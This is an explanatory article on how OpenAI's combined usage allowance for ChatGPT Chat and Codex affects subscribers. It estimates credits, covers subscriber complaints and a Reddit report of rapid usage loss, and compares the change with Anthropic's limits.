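Earlier in 2026, FinOps LLM measured a full week of Codex on Plus at about $67 in API prices, or about 1,675 credits at 4 cents each. The table gives a rough estimate of how much of that weekly allowance different amounts of Chat with GPT-6.2 Sol would use if OpenAI keeps the allowance the same size and counts reasoning in Chat against it.

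| Reasoning in Chat over a week | Credits | Share of the weekly allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 140 short questions, or 20 a day | 119 | 7% |
| The same 140 questions with four times as much reasoning | 434 | 26% |
| 140 questions, each about a different 100-page report | 560 | 33% |
| 3,000 short questions, the last known limit on Plus | 2,550 | 152% |

Someone who asks 20 short questions a day would give up about 7% of their coding, which they might not notice, while someone who analyses 20 long reports a day would give up a third. The last row shows how Decrypt and OpenAI can both be right. Under these assumptions, the old Chat limit alone was worth more than the entire Codex allowance, so a subscriber who used both in full would lose 60% of their usage. But hardly anyone types 3,000 questions a week, so the old limit allowed far more than most subscribers used.

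A Plus subscriber who uses only Chat would get about 280 short reasoning questions a day from this allowance, compared with about 430 under the old limit. If each question took four times as much reasoning, they would get about 77 a day. Few people need more than 77, but a researcher working through documents all day might. Such a subscriber could also reach a five-hour limit on reasoning in Chat for the first time.

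These numbers are only approximate, because the $67 measurement and the 3,000-message limit are both older than the current models, and OpenAI may count Chat and Codex at different rates.

On Business, the Pro option in Chat could make a larger difference. Each Premium seat costs $125 a month and includes 50 Pro messages a week, separate from Work and Codex. OpenAI charges 50 credits for each additional message, so at 4 cents a credit the included ones are worth about $100 a week. If OpenAI counted Pro messages against the shared allowance without enlarging it, only Premium users who use the option would be affected, but those who rely on it would lose a lot.

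### How to measure the real change

If OpenAI published the old and new limits in the same units, subscribers could tell whether they get less for the same price. Until it does, they can measure part of the change by repeating FinOps LLM's comparison of Codex usage with API prices.

If a full week on Plus still comes to about $67, OpenAI has added nothing for Chat. If it comes to about $94, the allowance has grown by 40%, as in the hypothetical case where nobody loses. A result below $67 would mean even people who only code are getting less. The comparison has to use the same model and speed before and after, cover enough weeks to average out differences between tasks, and account for any reset partway through a week.

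Even with a good measurement of Codex, the value of the old Chat limit would be uncertain, because OpenAI stopped publishing that limit in the summer. Subscribers can still compare the new allowance with their own past use. Someone who used to finish each week with both Codex and Chat reasoning to spare, and who now runs out on Thursday while doing the same work, is getting less than before, whatever the official total is.

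### What subscribers complained about

The first complaints came in early November, before anyone had used the shared allowance. On 2 November, the Swiss journalist Vogt (2026) argued in *ChatGPT legt Chat und Work zusammen* that the shared allowance was a bigger change than the new interface, and noted that OpenAI was keeping the allowance's size secret. Vogt was not in the test group and still had separate tabs for Chat and Work. The next day, Eric Hal Schwartz predicted in a TechRadar opinion piece that many paying customers would dislike accepting a combined limit in exchange for a more convenient ChatGPT.

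The complaints continued when Thibault Sottiaux announced the first release on 24 November. One X user replied that OpenAI was "killing" the "only feature that keeps ChatGPT sort of valuable as a subscription", according to Sunil. The user probably meant the separate Chat limit, though the quotation doesn't make this clear. Others said on social media and OpenAI's community forum that they feared getting less access to advanced reasoning models for the same fee, according to 凤凰网科技.

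AiSeek reports other complaints, including that the combined interface could feel crowded and be harder to navigate, and that a shared allowance would make it difficult to plan for intensive coding. The planning problem would exist even if nobody's total allowance fell. A developer who knows that a project needs most of a week's Codex allowance now also has to predict how many hard questions they will ask in Chat.

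These reactions are evidence of what subscribers value and how little they trust OpenAI on limits. They don't show that anyone's usage fell, because the people complaining were predicting the effect of an allowance whose size they didn't know. By the calculations above, someone who mostly uses Instant and asks a few harder questions a day would give up very little, although shared limits could make ChatGPT less appealing to everyday subscribers, according to the subheading of Schwartz's article. Those subscribers do lose some simplicity, because they could previously choose High for a question without thinking about what else they might need that week.

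The complaints may still influence what OpenAI does. McNeal reported that a similar backlash in October led OpenAI to cancel a planned cut to the Pro 200 allowance. OpenAI had told those subscribers that their allowance would halve, so they had a specific change to oppose, while people worried about the shared allowance have no such figure.

### The subscriber who lost 25% in seven minutes

In the best-known report of actual usage, a Plus subscriber wrote on Reddit that they had used a quarter of their five-hour allowance in seven minutes. Benedict Collins covered the post for TechRadar on 1 December and attributed such complaints to both the GPT-6.2 correction and the shared allowance, without separating their effects.

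The subscriber was probably not on the shared allowance. They must have posted on or before 1 December, and OpenAI had planned to make the change sometime in December. On 27 November, Free Press Journal reported that only a small group of Pro subscribers had the combined system. TechRadar wrote that the change had already happened, but OpenAI's guide to Astra still contradicted this four days later. OpenAI may have moved some Plus accounts early, possibly including this subscriber's.

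Subscribers can check whether Chat draws on their allowance. They can note the percentage in Settings → Usage, make sure nothing is running in Work, Codex or any connected app, and then ask Chat to analyse a long document at High. If the remaining allowance falls, Chat is drawing on it. A short question might use too little to change the percentage shown.

#### What else could explain it

A loss of 25% in seven minutes is close to what OpenAI's estimates allowed before the merger. At five Astra messages per five hours, one message uses 20% of the allowance. A single large task, perhaps with a short follow-up, could therefore use a quarter of it even if the plan had not changed. Codex can read many files and call the model dozens of times in seven minutes.

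The GPT-6.2 correction would have made the same work use more of the allowance. A task that used 25% after the correction would have used about 18% the week before if the subscriber was using GPT-6.2 Astra, or 20% with GPT-6.2 Sol. The correction could therefore explain 5 to 7 of the 25 percentage points, but the task would have used the rest even in the launch week.

Fast mode is another possible explanation. On Plus, it uses the included allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, so a task that would normally take 10% of the allowance takes 25%. The subscriber may not have used it, but without knowing the model, the speed and the size of the task, we can't tell whether the request used an unusually large amount or the allowance was smaller.

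The merger itself would not make a coding task use more tokens. It could raise the percentage only if OpenAI made the five-hour allowance smaller or if the subscriber was also using reasoning in Chat during those seven minutes. Chat use could hardly account for much of the loss unless the questions involved very long documents. A smaller allowance would run down faster for all Plus subscribers doing the same work as before, including those using older models that the correction didn't affect. Reports from people still using GPT-6 Sol would therefore be much better evidence about the merger than reports from people using GPT-6.2.

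Barlow's article on the correction came out on 26 November, the day after Decrypt's. Many subscribers therefore heard within about a day that the merger might lower their limits and that GPT-6.2 would make them reach those limits sooner. Anyone who then saw their allowance fall quickly could explain it either way, but only the correction had certainly taken effect.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's paid plans already counted conversations in Claude and coding in Claude Code, its coding agent, towards the same limits in 2025. A subscriber who spent the morning coding had less left for conversation in the afternoon, and ChatGPT subscribers are now moving into the same position. OpenAI's separate limit for Chat was an advantage over Claude for people who used both chat and a coding agent.

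凤凰网科技 calls Anthropic's September 2026 merger of Claude and Cowork a "similar adjustment" to OpenAI's, but neither it nor Sunil mentions any change to Anthropic's limits. The merger is therefore a precedent for OpenAI's new interface, but not necessarily for its shared allowance.

Anthropic has tightened its limits more than once because of coding agents. In 2025 it introduced weekly limits for paying subscribers, Al-Sibai reported in *Claude Code Red*. Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand" for Claude Code, especially on its Max plans, which cost $100 to $200 a month. It also said a small number of users had abused their access. OpenAI's warning in November also concerned only a small fraction of the heaviest users, but OpenAI did not accuse them of abuse.

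In May 2026 Anthropic did the opposite of OpenAI's merger by separating some usage from its main allowance. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), it restored support for outside agent tools such as OpenClaw on its paid plans, but gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for using them. Heavy use of an outside agent would then use up that credit without reducing the main Claude allowance. Subscribers disliked this too, though Anthropic said the new rules suited the way most people used Claude.

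A separate credit prevents an agent from using up the allowance for conversation, but a subscriber who doesn't use outside agents can't spend that credit on anything else. A shared allowance avoids this waste, but one long task can leave no reasoning for the rest of the week. Neither company's design is more generous in itself, because a company can make either one larger or smaller.

#### What pressure on computing capacity explains

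A flat monthly price works when most subscribers use much less than they could. In conversation, how fast people can type and read limits their usage, but agents don't have that limit. As Axios noted, they can use computing resources far faster than any person could, and a subscriber can leave one running overnight.

OpenAI has a good reason to measure ChatGPT's usage in tokens. Once Work's abilities are part of the main conversation, a single message can start a task that runs for hours, so a limit of 3,000 messages would no longer usefully cap OpenAI's costs. Anthropic addresses the same problem with weekly limits and a separate credit. Gangwar reported in August that OpenAI had also restored the five-hour limit on Plus, partly to manage its computing resources.

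Pressure on capacity is a weaker explanation for putting Chat and Codex under one limit. OpenAI could have controlled its costs just as well by measuring both in tokens and keeping two separate allowances. A shared allowance could even lead subscribers to use more computing, since someone who never used their Chat allowance can now use that part for Codex. In the hypothetical example, a developer who used to stop at 100 units could use 140.

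That gives OpenAI a reason to set the total below the sum of the old limits. Suppose 1,000 developers each used all 100 units of Work and Codex but only 5 of their 40 units in Chat, for a total of 105,000 units. With a shared allowance of 140 units each, they could use 140,000, a third more computing for the same subscription fees. OpenAI could keep its costs the same by setting the allowance at 105. These developers would lose nothing, but a subscriber who had used both limits fully would lose a quarter of their usage. An allowance smaller than the old total therefore needn't mean that OpenAI is trying to spend less on its subscribers as a group.

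Competition gives OpenAI a reason not to reduce what subscribers get. Axios described Anthropic's restrictions in May as an opening for OpenAI to attract Anthropic's heaviest users to Codex. If the shared allowance is much smaller than the limits it replaces, Anthropic would have the same opportunity with OpenAI's customers. Pro subscribers, who pay $100 to $500 a month, would have the most reason to leave.
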